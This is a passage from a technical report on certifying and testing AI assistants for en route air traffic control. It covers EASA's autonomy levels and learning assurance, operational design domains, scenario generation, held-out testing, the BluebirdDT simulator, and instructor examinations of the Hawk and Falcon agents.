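EASA's demands depend partly on how much the system does by itself. Issue 02 sorts systems into levels.

| Level | What the system does | Authority of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a decision, for example by proposing options | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while the user can check and overrule every decision | Full |
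| 2B | Makes some decisions itself under supervision, and can share out tasks anew during the work | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user steps in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

Based on their published descriptions, the AISA monitor would be level 1A, and ASTRA and IPAS would be level 1B. DLR's digital controller, DIRC, would be 2A if the division of work is fixed in advance and 2B if it can change during a shift. A system gets the level of its most advanced capability, and a developer unsure between two levels should assume the higher one.

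For the learned component, EASA has introduced "learning assurance". Ordinary software assurance checks that programmers have implemented each requirement correctly, but nobody writes a trained model's rules line by line. Developers must therefore show that they have found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model performs well enough on data it has not seen. Three of the objectives directly concern performance across scenarios.

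A dataset is complete if it covers the whole ODD. To check this, EASA suggests dividing each parameter into bands, so that the domain becomes a grid of cells, and counting the data points in each cell. An empty cell is a condition for which the model has no examples. There is no standard pass mark. Drawing on MLEAP, its two-year research project on approving machine learning, EASA concludes that developers must judge completeness case by case, with several methods and a lot of expert work.

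A dataset is representative if conditions occur in it as often as they do in operation. Standard statistical tests can compare the two distributions. A representative dataset can still be incomplete. If one encounter in 10,000 is head-on, a representative sample of 10,000 encounters will contain about one, which is too few to train or test on. EASA also wants the data to reflect differences among users, such as their accents. Accents caused problems for the speech recognisers in the Singapore study.

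The third objective concerns generalisation. EASA asks for a "quantifiable" limit on how much worse the model may do in operation than in development:

```
gap = | expected error in operation − error on training data |

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ
```

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap and δ is the risk that the limit does not hold. One classic result gives a limit from the number of training examples n and the model's VC dimension d, which measures how flexible the model is:

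```
gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )
```

With a million training examples, a VC dimension of 10,000 and δ at 5 per cent, the limit is 0.23. The developer could promise only that the error rate in operation will be within 23 percentage points of the training error rate, which is useless for separating aircraft. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

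The alternative is a large separate test set. With 10,000 independent test situations, another standard result (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the operating error within 1.4 percentage points of the test error, with 95 per cent probability. Both limits hold only if situations in service come from the same mix as those in the data. A move to another sector breaks that assumption, so neither limit applies to performance there.

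### What is binding and what is still a proposal

None of these objectives is a general legal requirement yet. EASA states in Issue 02 that the paper is not definitive guidance, though the agency can refer to it in an individual certification project. The paper excludes level 3 systems and models that keep learning in service. Its learning assurance material also excludes reinforcement learning, which most separation agents in the research literature use. Developers of those agents can still follow the parts on the concept of operations, the OD and the safety assessment, which apply to every kind of learning.

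EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA says respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers systems that assist people or team up with them. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to each area of aviation.

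On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and facts) and level 3 (EASA, 2026), so it should cover the agents that Issue 02 left out. Comments closed on 12 August.

The rules were still not close to final in September, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on NPA 2025-07 had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. That month, EASA (2026) also suggested questions for aviation authorities to ask developers in the meantime, including what the limits of the operational domain are and what the system should not be used for.

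Regulation (EU) 2017/373 already requires providers of air traffic services to assess the safety of any change to their equipment or procedures, whether or not the change involves AI. A written description of the conditions the assistant must handle is useful for that assessment, even if no rule requires one.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is less specific, setting out principles instead of numbered objectives. The agency wants to rely on existing safety processes and industry standards where it can, begin with lower-risk uses, and treat a model that is fixed before approval differently from one that keeps learning. A joint industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, may bring the two regulators' approaches closer. Werner and colleagues expected it to be first published in 2026.

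### One domain and two sectors

Suppose a developer has built a conflict-resolution assistant for one en route sector, and the unit next door wants to use it too. The developer has written an ODD with eight parameters, and the second unit compares it with a month of its own recorded traffic. (All the figures are invented.)

| Parameter | ODD from the first sector | Second sector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
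| Altitude | 24,500–36,500 feet | 19,500–36,500 feet | Outside below 24,500 feet |
| Aircraft in the sector | 2–14 | 2–17 | Outside above 14 |
| Aircraft climbing or descending | Up to 8, but only 4 when more than 10 are present | Up to 7, sometimes with 12 present | Combination outside |
| Angle between tracks | 20–130° | 20–180° | Outside above 130° |
| Ground speed | 380–540 knots | 270–530 knots | Outside below 380 knots |
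| Wind | 0–100 knots | 0–85 knots | Inside |
| Time from instruction to response | 5–40 seconds | 5–35 seconds | Inside |
| Separation minimum | 5 nautical miles | 5 nautical miles | Inside |

The second sector falls outside on five of the eight. The assistant might still work there, but nobody has evidence that it does.

The row for climbing and descending aircraft is the easiest to get wrong. The ODD allows 12 aircraft in the sector and allows 7 aircraft to be changing level, but not both at once, because that combination never occurred in the first sector. A check that compared only the lowest and highest values would miss this restriction and pass the row. EASA provides for such cases by letting the range of one parameter depend on the value of another.

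The unit could use the assistant only for traffic inside the domain. This is manageable for altitude, since the controller can see which aircraft are below 24,500 feet. Limiting it to 14 aircraft is much worse, because the assistant would become unavailable just as the sector got busiest, and the controller would have to take back every open conflict with the least time to deal with them. The developer should extend the range of aircraft counts, with new data and new tests, before the unit relies on the assistant.

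Even the rows marked "inside" need checking. If the wind is usually 20 to 40 knots in the first sector and 60 to 85 knots in the second, both fall within the range, but most of the second sector's traffic flies in conditions that were rare in training. The distribution column in the DLR format would show this.

The table also omits any parameter that nobody thought of. Suppose the second sector borders a military training area that closes part of the airspace on some afternoons. The first sector has nothing like it, so the ODD has no row for closed airspace, and the assistant could propose a turn straight through it while all eight parameters were within their ranges. This is a novelty in Kaakai and colleagues' terms. The best way to find it before the assistant goes live is to ask the second sector's controllers what they deal with that isn't in the table.

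### Too narrow or too wide

A developer can get good test results by shrinking the domain. If five of the ranges each exclude a fifth of the situations in the sector, and the exclusions are independent, the assistant covers 0.8 to the power of 5, or 33 per cent, of what the controller faces. Even if it is excellent within that third, the controller has to keep track of whether it is currently useful, and would probably stop looking at it.

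A domain such as "any en route sector in Europe" has the opposite problem. Of the eight parameters above, the separation minimum has one value, and splitting each of the other seven into five bands gives a grid of 5 to the power of 7, or 78,125, cells. Many, though not all, of these combinations are possible. At 100 simulated runs per cell and ten seconds per run, a thousand computers could cover the grid in about a day. But a sector with 20 conflicts a day produces only 7,300 a year, or fewer than one for every ten cells, so most of the simulated results would have no real traffic to check them against. Three more parameters with five bands each, perhaps for airspace structure, aircraft mix and local procedures, would bring the grid to almost 10 million cells. Testers would then have to choose a small share of the combinations and justify the choice.

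Developers usually need several attempts to decide how wide the operational design domain (ODD) should be. EASA expects this and suggests that they could stop revising the ODD once the model meets its performance requirements. If applied carelessly, this rule gives developers an incentive to exclude every condition in which the model performs badly. A unit considering an assistant should therefore ask what share of its own traffic the ODD covers, as well as what the test score is.

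## Building test scenarios and checking the simulator

To test a row of an operational design domain, such as "angle between tracks, 20 to 180 degrees", a tester has to specify the type, route, entry time, entry level and exit level of every aircraft in the simulator, as well as the wind and the pilots' response times. The tester also has to choose these values so that the condition occurs. Suppose a test calls for two aircraft at the same level to meet where their routes cross at right angles. One enters 80 nautical miles from the crossing at 480 knots and takes 10 minutes to reach it. The other enters 60 nautical miles away at 450 knots and takes 8 minutes. If both enter at the same moment, they pass about 11 nautical miles apart, so the test contains no conflict. For them to meet, the faster aircraft has to enter two minutes before the slower one.

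For this reason, a tester should first run each new scenario with nobody giving instructions, to confirm that it produces the intended conflict and no others. *AirTrafficGen* adds a rule from real operations that an aircraft should not need attention in its first two minutes in the sector, because neighbouring controllers don't hand over aircraft that are about to cause a problem.

### Four sources of scenarios

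Recorded traffic contains the real mix of routes, aircraft types and busy hours, including unwritten local habits. NATS has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, according to Pepper and colleagues. But controllers have already resolved the conflicts in recorded traffic. *DiTSG* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a year of arrivals to one runway at Incheon airport in South Korea, and in its recorded test scenes no two aircraft were ever within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other at the same time. To recover the original conflicts, a tester has to start the scenario when the aircraft enter the sector and leave out the controller's later instructions.

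Yoon and colleagues also trained a model on these recordings to generate new two-minute scenes with a chosen number of aircraft and chosen landing times. About one in a thousand generated scenes broke the separation minimum. The aircraft in these scenes already fly as if a controller were directing them, so the scenes are probably more useful as background traffic than as tests of conflict resolution.

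Instructors write exercises that include the conflicts missing from recordings. The NATS basic course has about 30 practice exercises of increasing difficulty, all set in an invented sector called Medway. Each conflict tests a particular skill, so a failure is fairly easy to interpret. But writing these exercises takes a lot of expert time, which limits their number and variety. An agent that does well in Medway may also still do badly in other sectors.

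In procedural generation, a program draws scenarios from stated ranges. The generator that Pepper and colleagues built for their London simulator varies traffic density, conflict geometry, weather and the conditions at the sector boundary, and it can reproduce any scenario from its random seed. Procedural generation is the easiest way to fill a particular cell of the grid, but it cannot vary anything that has no parameter.

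Random placement can also change two conditions at once, the number of aircraft and the number of interactions between them. In the random baseline for *AirTrafficGen*, 10 aircraft produced 2.9 interacting pairs on average and 30 aircraft produced 28.4. About 6.5 per cent of possible pairs interacted in both cases, but the number of possible pairs rose from 45 to 435. Tripling the traffic therefore produced about ten times as many interactions, so if an agent failed in the busier scenarios, a tester could not tell which increase caused the failure.

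A language model can turn a plain-language request into a scenario, such as three aircraft in a line with a fourth climbing through their levels. The scenario may match the request but not resemble any traffic a controller has seen. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of road traffic research, raises this concern about controllable generators in general, because stronger constraints make the scenarios less realistic.

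| Source | What it covers well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | The real mix and local habits | Unresolved conflicts, rare events, future routes |
| Instructors' exercises | Particular skills at a known difficulty | Variety, other sectors |
| Procedural generation | Large numbers, exact parameter values | Anything without a parameter |
| Language models | Unusual combinations on request | Assured realism |

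A tester will usually need several of these methods. For example, recordings can supply realistic ranges for a procedural generator, and controllers can describe awkward situations for a language model to write up in many versions.

### How AirTrafficGen writes traffic

*AirTrafficGen* first reduces the sector to a graph that a language model can read as text. It places a node every 20 nautical miles along each route and merges route points within 20 miles of each other. The graph keeps only the length of the routes and where they meet. The 20-mile figure comes from discussions with controllers. Two aircraft count as interacting if they would come within 20 miles of each other and the ranges of levels they will pass through overlap. At that distance, a controller has two to three minutes to act.

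Time also moves in steps. A jet advances one node per step and a turboprop one node every two steps. Two aircraft interact if they are on the same node at the same time or swap nodes in one step. In this small example, delaying one aircraft by a step removes the interaction:

```
Route 1:  A – B – C – D – E
Route 2:  F – G – C – H

Jet 1 on route 1, enters at step 0   →  at C at step 2
Jet 2 on route 2, enters at step 0   →  at C at step 2   (interaction)
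Jet 2 on route 2, enters at step 1   →  at C at step 3   (no interaction)
```

The prompt explains these rules and tells the model to first find where the routes cross, then place the aircraft, and finally trace every aircraft step by step to look for unrequested interactions. The model returns a structured list with each aircraft's entry time, route and speed, plus entry and exit levels in the full version. BluebirdDT, the London simulator, can load the list directly.

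The researchers tested 14 models on ten invented sectors. One task was to place up to 30 aircraft with no interactions, and another was to place 10 aircraft with a requested number of interacting pairs. The table gives averages over the ten sectors, and zero is a perfect score.

| Model | Unwanted pairs, 10 aircraft | Unwanted pairs, 30 aircraft | Error when asked for 1 pair | Error when asked for 5 pairs |
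|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 2.9 | 28.4 | 1.95 | 2.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.4 | 16.0 | 0.5 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.7 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The models were better at avoiding interactions than at producing an exact number of them. When asked for five interacting pairs, more than half of the 14 models did worse than random placement. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are stronger, so counting errors are probably no longer the main obstacle. A program can also count the interactions and send the model a list of its mistakes. Several models needed only such a list to correct them.

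The benchmarks kept all aircraft at one level and changed one parameter at a time. For traffic that climbs and descends, the evidence is a set of worked examples. In one, the model had to make a conflict harder to solve, so it added an aircraft at the intermediate level that a controller would probably have used to separate the others. This is sensible, but the researchers left trials with controllers to future work.

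The coarse graph also limits what a tester can specify. Two aircraft that interact on a 20-mile grid may pass 15 miles apart without instructions, which is not a conflict under a 5-mile minimum. The run without instructions in the full simulator will show which scenarios contain a real conflict.

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) want a scenario generator for BluebirdDT to produce correct counts. They would also reword prompts to see whether the results change, have controllers rate the scenarios, and compare the generated traffic with real traffic from other days or sectors.

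### How many combinations to test

Take five parameters for the busier sector next door from the earlier example, with four levels each. (The levels are invented.)

| Parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the sector | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Angle between tracks | 30° | 80° | 130° | 180° |
| Wind | 10 knots | 35 knots | 60 knots | 85 knots |
| Pilot response | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 25 seconds | 35 seconds |
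| Aircraft changing level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

There are 4 to the power of 5, or 1,024, combinations. Many faults need only one or two conditions to appear, so a tester can begin with a much smaller set that includes every pair of values. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 160 pairs of values. One test covers 10 of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary. This set of 16 is enough. Each number is one test, and its digits give the levels of the five parameters in the order of the table:

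```
11111   21222   31333   41444
12234   22143   32412   42321
13342   23431   33124   43213
14423   24314   34241   44132
```

Any two columns of digits contain all 16 pairs of values exactly once. But there are 640 triples of values, and 16 tests with 10 triples each can cover at most 160, or a quarter. Suppose the assistant fails only when 17 aircraft are present, two of them meet head-on and the pilot takes 35 seconds to respond. The only test with 17 aircraft and a head-on meeting is 44132, where the pilot responds in 25 seconds. The assistant would pass all 16 tests but fail in 16 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

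| Tests | What they can cover completely |
|---|---|
| 16 | Every pair of values |
| 64 | Every triple |
| 256 | Every set of four |
| 1,024 | Every combination |

Pepper and colleagues report that BluebirdDT runs a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so a 30-minute scenario takes 36 seconds. One computer could run all 1,024 scenarios in about ten hours, so computing time is not a good reason to stop at 16 here. An instructor watching each run at normal speed would need 512 hours for the full grid and 8 hours for the small set. The small set therefore suits tests that people judge, and the full grid suits measures that a computer can count, such as losses of separation. With many more parameters, even tests scored by computer would need a selection of scenarios.

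Controllers can improve the selection by naming combinations of three or four conditions that worry them, and the tester should add these even if the arithmetic doesn't require them. Some tests should also use values between the grid's levels, because a network with ten input slots might fail at exactly 11 aircraft, which this grid skips. Each combination needs more than one run because the wind and the pilots vary. The number of runs depends on how small a failure rate the tester has to rule out.

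### Holding out whole families

A held-out scenario is one that neither the model nor its developers have seen. Machine learning developers usually set aside a random sample of the data, which can contain near copies of the training data. Yoon and colleagues cut their recordings into two-minute scenes, each starting six seconds after the one before, so neighbouring scenes share 19 of their 20 time steps. A random split of the 991,665 scenes would have left almost every test scene with a close neighbour in the training data. They split the scenes by date instead, using the earliest 90 per cent for training and the rest for testing.

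Splitting by date removes the near copies, but both parts still contain arrivals to the same runway. The result applies to later traffic at Incheon and gives little information about other airports. The data to hold out depends on the claim the tester wants to make.

| Claim | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| It works on future traffic in this sector | The most recent weeks, plus some from other seasons |
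| It works in sectors it has not seen | Whole sectors |
| It copes with heavier traffic | Everything above a stated density |
| It can handle a new type of conflict | Every scenario of that type, in all sectors |

Suppose a developer has 100 scenarios from each of ten sectors. Holding out a random fifth for testing leaves about 80 scenarios from every sector in training, so an agent that has memorised the ten route structures can pass. Holding out two whole sectors gives the same number of test scenarios, and memorised routes don't help with them. The score will probably be lower, but it is the relevant one for a unit in an eleventh sector. Two sectors are still a small sample, however many scenarios each contains. If resources allow, the developer can train ten copies of the agent, leaving out a different sector each time, and test each copy on the sector left out of its training.

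Developers can also spoil a test set by using it repeatedly, even if the model never trains on it. If 20 versions of an agent all pass 90 per cent of scenarios in the long run, their scores on a set of 100 scenarios will still vary by several points through luck, and the best score will be about 95 on average. A developer who keeps that version and reports its score overstates its performance by about five points, because it would score about 90 on a new set.

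Feedback has a similar effect. Carvell and colleagues let developers run the practice exercises freely but kept the exam exercises hidden, as the college does with trainees. After the first exam, in January 2025, the developers of the agent Hawk revised it using the examiners' written comments, and it did better in a second exam in August. The researchers describe only three exam exercises, so the second exam probably used the same ones. The revisions were general, such as looking for conflicts earlier, and may well help in other exercises, but improvement on new exercises would be stronger evidence. Keane and colleagues mention 12 versions of the exam, which would allow several rounds of testing with new exercises.

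The safest approach is to keep one set of scenarios for training, another for choosing between versions, and a final test set held by someone outside the development team. Once the developers have seen detailed results from the final set, they can tune the assistant to it, so the tester needs a new one.

### BluebirdDT and how its makers checked it

BluebirdDT is a digital twin, a simulator built from real operational data to reproduce a particular airspace. NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter built it for Project Bluebird, their joint research programme on AI for air traffic control. The simulator covers the en route airspace of London's area control centre, from 19,500 to 66,000 feet, and combines radar tracks, flight plans, controllers' clearances, transfer agreements and weather. A tester can hand one sector to an agent while the aircraft elsewhere follow their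 recorded paths.

Inside the agent's sector, the simulator has to calculate how each aircraft responds to instructions that nobody gave on the day. It starts from BADA, a standard model of aircraft performance from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Leaving out a correction for temperature, the rate of climb is:

```
rate of climb = (thrust − drag) · airspeed / (mass · g) · f
```

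Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and f is the share of the surplus energy that goes into height instead of speed. BADA gives one answer for each aircraft type, but real flights differ. For descents, the Bluebird team therefore replaced the fixed drag with a curve learned from recorded flights, where h is the altitude:

```
drag(h) = average(h) + α₁·φ₁(h) + α₂·φ₂(h) + …
```

The φ curves are the typical ways flights differ from the average. The simulator draws new weights α for each flight, so two Boeing 737s with the same clearance will descend differently. With all the weights at zero, the model predicts an average flight. It treats airspeed the same way, and uses thrust instead of drag for climbs.

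Pepper and colleagues compared this average prediction with a week of real traffic. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the mean error in airspeed was 17 knots, against 23 for BADA, and the mean error in rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, against 1,009. This is a clear improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute would still exceed the 1,000-foot vertical separation minimum if it lasted two minutes. The week began on 1 July 2019, and Keane and colleagues give the model's training period as July to September 2019, so the comparison may include flights from the training data. It also cannot show how the model performs in winter or with today's airline procedures.

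The training exercises needed a separate check, because the NATS college has its own simulator and a small difference in climb rate could remove a conflict that an instructor had placed on purpose. The team took logs of real trainees' sessions, gave the same clearances at the same times in BluebirdDT, and compared the aircraft's positions. Instructors suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 5 flight levels (500 feet), half the separation minimum in each direction. If two aircraft are each 2.5 miles out in opposite directions, the distance between them is wrong by the full 5 miles. Carvell and colleagues report these results for the three exam exercises:

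| Exercise | Trainee sessions | Aircraft within the limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

Exercise 3 has the smallest mean horizontal error but the most aircraft outside the limits, about one in 13, so a good average can hide a few badly simulated aircraft. The team checked those aircraft by hand to make sure they neither created nor removed a conflict. For the 31 practice exercises, Pepper and colleagues give only the average error per exercise. All 31 averages are well within the limits, but some individual aircraft may be outside them.

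The check left out aircraft that never entered the Medway sector, aircraft that received a clearance BluebirdDT doesn't use, and sessions that ended early. These exclusions are reasonable for exercises where the agents use only the supported clearances. But trainees may use unusual clearances when a plan has gone wrong, and an instructor may stop a session for the same reason, so the check could underrepresent the hardest moments. The check also compares one simulator with another, so it doesn't show whether either matches real aircraft.

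BluebirdDT's simulation of the London airspace has other gaps. It does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, and it treats an instruction to fly at a given speed "or greater" as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. The team leaves emergency, military and police aircraft out of its data, and someone has to set up events such as a radio failure by hand. Keane and colleagues say they do not yet claim to have assured the simulator for its intended use.

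Project Bluebird has made part of the system public. Its *bluebird_dt* package contains the core simulator, and *bluebird-gymnasium* adds training environments for five sectors (X, Y, I, Xplus and Springfield). These should make it easier to compare agents from different laboratories, but they cannot serve as hidden tests because anyone can train on them.

### When the simulator's errors look like the agent's

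Suppose an agent clears an aircraft to climb 4,000 feet, through the level of crossing traffic that is two and a half minutes away. A real aircraft of that type climbs at 2,000 feet per minute and finishes in two minutes. If the simulated aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute, it takes 2 minutes 40 seconds, and the run may end in a loss of separation. If the simulator makes this mistake only in the new sector, perhaps because it has less data from there, the agent will seem to generalise badly.

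The opposite error is more dangerous. If the simulated aircraft climb too fast in every sector, an agent can learn to rely on this and will then do equally well in training and held-out sectors. The agent has generalised only within one simulator, although its results look excellent to the tester. Holding out more sectors will not reveal the problem, but changing the aircraft model might. BluebirdDT lets a tester train an agent with one model and test it with another. A large drop in performance would show that the agent depends on details of the simulated aircraft, but not which model is closer to reality.

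Replayed traffic can also cause false failures, because the recorded aircraft in neighbouring sectors do not react to the agent. If the agent sends an aircraft out of the sector two minutes later than in the recording, that aircraft may conflict with another that a real controller would have moved.

A tester can measure what share of the failures comes from the simulator by repeating the college check with real traffic. The tester replays the clearances that human controllers gave in the old and new sectors and lets the simulator move the aircraft. Losses of separation are very rare in real traffic, so nearly all of those in the replay must come from the simulator or from errors in the recorded clearances. For example, Keane and colleagues report that the source system sometimes logs "descend when ready" as "descend now", so the simulated aircraft descends too early. If the replay produces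 two losses per 1,000 flights in the old sector and nine in the new one, the tester should repair the simulation of the new sector before drawing conclusions about the agent.

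## Examining an air traffic control agent as a trainee controller

Besides good scenarios and a simulator that moves the aircraft correctly, a tester needs a standard for handling traffic well. NATS regularly applies such a standard to people. New controllers must complete its five-month Area Basic course before they start advanced training. Machine Basic Training is a version of this course for AI agents. Carvell and colleagues developed it over a year of workshops with working controllers and college instructors, and it runs in BluebirdDT.

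### Which parts of the course the agents take

On the human course, a "pseudo-pilot" plays the pilots in the simulator and answers the trainee by voice. The trainee watches a radar display and notes each instruction on paper strips. Instructors grade six competencies, four of which Machine Basic Training keeps at least in part.

| Competency | What instructors look for | Graded for agents |
|---|---|---|
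| Safety | Clearances that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows | Yes |
| Controlling | Accurate turns, well-timed climbs and descents, allowance for aircraft performance | Yes |
| Planning | A plan for the whole sector that takes later traffic into account | Yes |
| Coordination | Timely agreements with neighbouring sectors, and aircraft that leave as agreed | Partly |
| Communication | Correct phraseology and good use of the radio frequency | No |
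| Human factors | Attitude to training, resilience after mistakes | No |

Carvell and colleagues wanted to keep the scope broad but drop objectives that would complicate an agent's design and are not part of the core task of keeping traffic apart. They left out communication because the agents send clearances as text in a fixed format, through a programming interface. They have not yet worked out what human factors should mean for a machine, and call this a critical part of future work. The simulator sets coordination agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so an agent must meet them but does not negotiate them.

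Leaving out the radio also makes the control task easier. BluebirdDT lets an agent send several instructions at once, whereas a controller can speak to only one aircraft at a time. If a clearance and the pilot's reply together take 10 seconds, the last of eight clearances starts 70 seconds after the first, and an airliner at 480 knots covers more than 9 nautical miles in that time. A plan that works in the examination would fail on a real frequency if it depends on eight simultaneous instructions. The problem would be worst in heavy traffic.

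### How the examination works

Instructors comment on the agents' practice runs. The examination itself consists of three hidden exercises of 30 minutes each. An instructor watches each run, knowing which parts of the usual course do not apply, and writes a report with one of four grades for each competency:

- Fully achieved
- Mostly achieved, with some minor errors
- Partly achieved, with significant errors and cause for concern
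- Not achieved, with major errors or a lack of technique

A certified assessor then reads the three sets of reports together and decides whether the candidate is satisfactory or unsatisfactory in each competency. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor looks into every grade below "fully achieved" and reads the instructor's reasons for it. A small isolated mistake will probably not fail a candidate, but the same mistake in several runs may, because it suggests a fault in technique. Human trainees should get mostly full marks.

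### Hawk and Falcon

Two prototype agents have taken the examination. Hawk follows a decision tree that its developers wrote from controller interviews, training materials and instructors' comments on the practice exercises. One set of rules resolves conflicts, and another is meant to shorten routes and bring aircraft to their cruising levels sooner. Falcon, which has no such rules, represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and levels. It adjusts these with an evolutionary search algorithm, CMA-ES, until the paths are safe and efficient and meet the agreed exit conditions.

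Carvell and colleagues report these final judgements:

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

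Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on its search. It did worse than Hawk on controlling, where instructors expect orderly, repeatable methods but Falcon tended to look for the most efficient path. Hawk's rules came partly from controllers, so its solutions looked more familiar.

In January, Hawk failed to get aircraft to their exit levels three times across two of the exercises. One aircraft missed by so much that it affected two sectors above. The assessor noted that Hawk had not tried to make that aircraft circle to lose height. Its developers then gave exit levels more priority, and in August every aircraft reached the agreed level. The developers also changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position for later climbs and descents. The assessor had found Hawk's plans short-term in January but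 saw consistent forward planning in August.

The January results also depended on the computers that the agents ran on. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the air navigation providers' trade association, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the team had to limit how far ahead one unnamed agent planned so that it could keep up with the examination in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon attributes this to limited processing power and considers the underlying design sound. He may be right, but an agent that needs more time than the traffic allows is still limited, and busier traffic would probably make the problem worse. Testers should record the computer and the planning horizon with the test conditions.

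### Separation kept and separation ensured

Neither agent lost separation, but both failed on safety. Falcon's assessor noted "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured". An assessor counted six times when Hawk failed to ensure separation and one unsafe clearance "with retrospective headings applied", which probably means that Hawk gave the turns needed to make the clearance safe only after issuing it. Carvell and colleagues do not say which of Hawk's two examinations this comment comes from, so it is unclear whether Hawk's safety improved between them.

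An agent keeps separation if the aircraft do not come too close during the run, but it ensures separation only if they would still have stayed apart had the wind, the pilot's response or the aircraft's performance been different. Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same level at 480 knots, on tracks that cross at right angles. The first will reach the crossing in 12 minutes, when the second will still be 10 nautical miles from it. They should pass about 7 miles apart, so an agent might leave them alone. But if the first aircraft meets a headwind 20 knots stronger than forecast, it will be 4 miles short of the crossing after 12 minutes, and the closest distance will shrink to about 4 miles, which is a loss of separation. A controller could rule this out by keeping the two aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically until their tracks have crossed.

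The simulator was unlikely to expose this weakness by itself. Pepper and colleagues explain that, for the college exercises, BluebirdDT uses an aircraft model tuned to copy the college's simulator, and Carvell and colleagues leave exercises with randomised aircraft performance for later. An agent can therefore safely rely on exact predictions in the examination, and the instructors have to imagine for themselves what would happen with a stronger headwind or a slow pilot.

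Even with realistic randomness, a short test would probably miss the fault. Suppose each of Hawk's six failures to ensure separation had a 1 per cent chance of ending in an actual loss. The chance of seeing no loss in the 90 minutes of the examination would be 0.99 to the power of 6, or 94 per cent. At the same rate in service, four such clearances an hour would lead to a loss about every 25 hours. (The 1 per cent is invented.)

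The instructors' standard seems right for an assistant working under supervision. A computer can recheck every aircraft at each radar update and correct its plan, while a busy controller may not notice that an aircraft is late, and this justifies some difference in margins. But the correction still has to reach the pilot over a radio channel that may be in use, and the pilot has to act in time. If the computer fails or a controller takes over, the controller inherits every conflict that the agent was planning to fix later.

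### How far the instructors agree

A judgement like this is of little use if other instructors would disagree with it. Carvell and colleagues checked this with 19 runs of about 30 minutes each, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors scored each run independently. The researchers report a mean Spearman's rho of 0.59 and a Kendall's W of 0.64 for agreement between instructors.

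Spearman's rho compares the order in which two instructors rank the same runs. It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties,

```
ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))
```

where n is the number of runs and d is the difference between the two ranks of a run. Suppose one instructor ranks five runs, from best to worst, as A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them as B, A, D, E, C. The squared differences add up to 8, so rho is 0.6, close to the average pair in the study. The two agree on the best pair of runs, but the second instructor puts the first one's middle run last.

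Kendall's W measures agreement among all the instructors at once, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. It carries almost the same information as the mean rho. With m instructors and few ties,

```
mean ρ = (m · W − 1) / (m − 1)
```

With seven instructors, a W of 0.64 implies a mean rho of 0.58, so the two results should count as one piece of evidence.

To see whether chance could explain the agreement, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores and recalculated both figures. The real values were clearly higher than the shuffled ones, which rules out random marking but is only a minimal test. Ranks alone would miss an instructor who is one grade stricter than everyone else. The researchers also calculated an intraclass correlation for agreement, which is sensitive to such differences, and found similar results. Instructors scored agents about as consistently as trainees, even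 though they have far more experience of trainees' mistakes than of an optimiser's.

Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. A mean rho of 0.59 seems closer to moderate, high enough to separate good runs from poor ones but too low to treat a one-grade change in a single run as progress. Averaging several instructors' scores would improve reliability. If 0.59 is roughly the reliability of one instructor's score, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.74 for the average of two and 0.81 for three. The examination gets some of the same benefit from using three runs and an assessor who reads the reasons behind the grades.

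Some of Hawk's improvement does not depend much on who marked it, because anyone can check whether an aircraft reached its exit level. A second assessor's opinion would be most useful on whether Hawk now planned ahead well enough, which is more a matter of judgement.

### The case for expert marking and its costs

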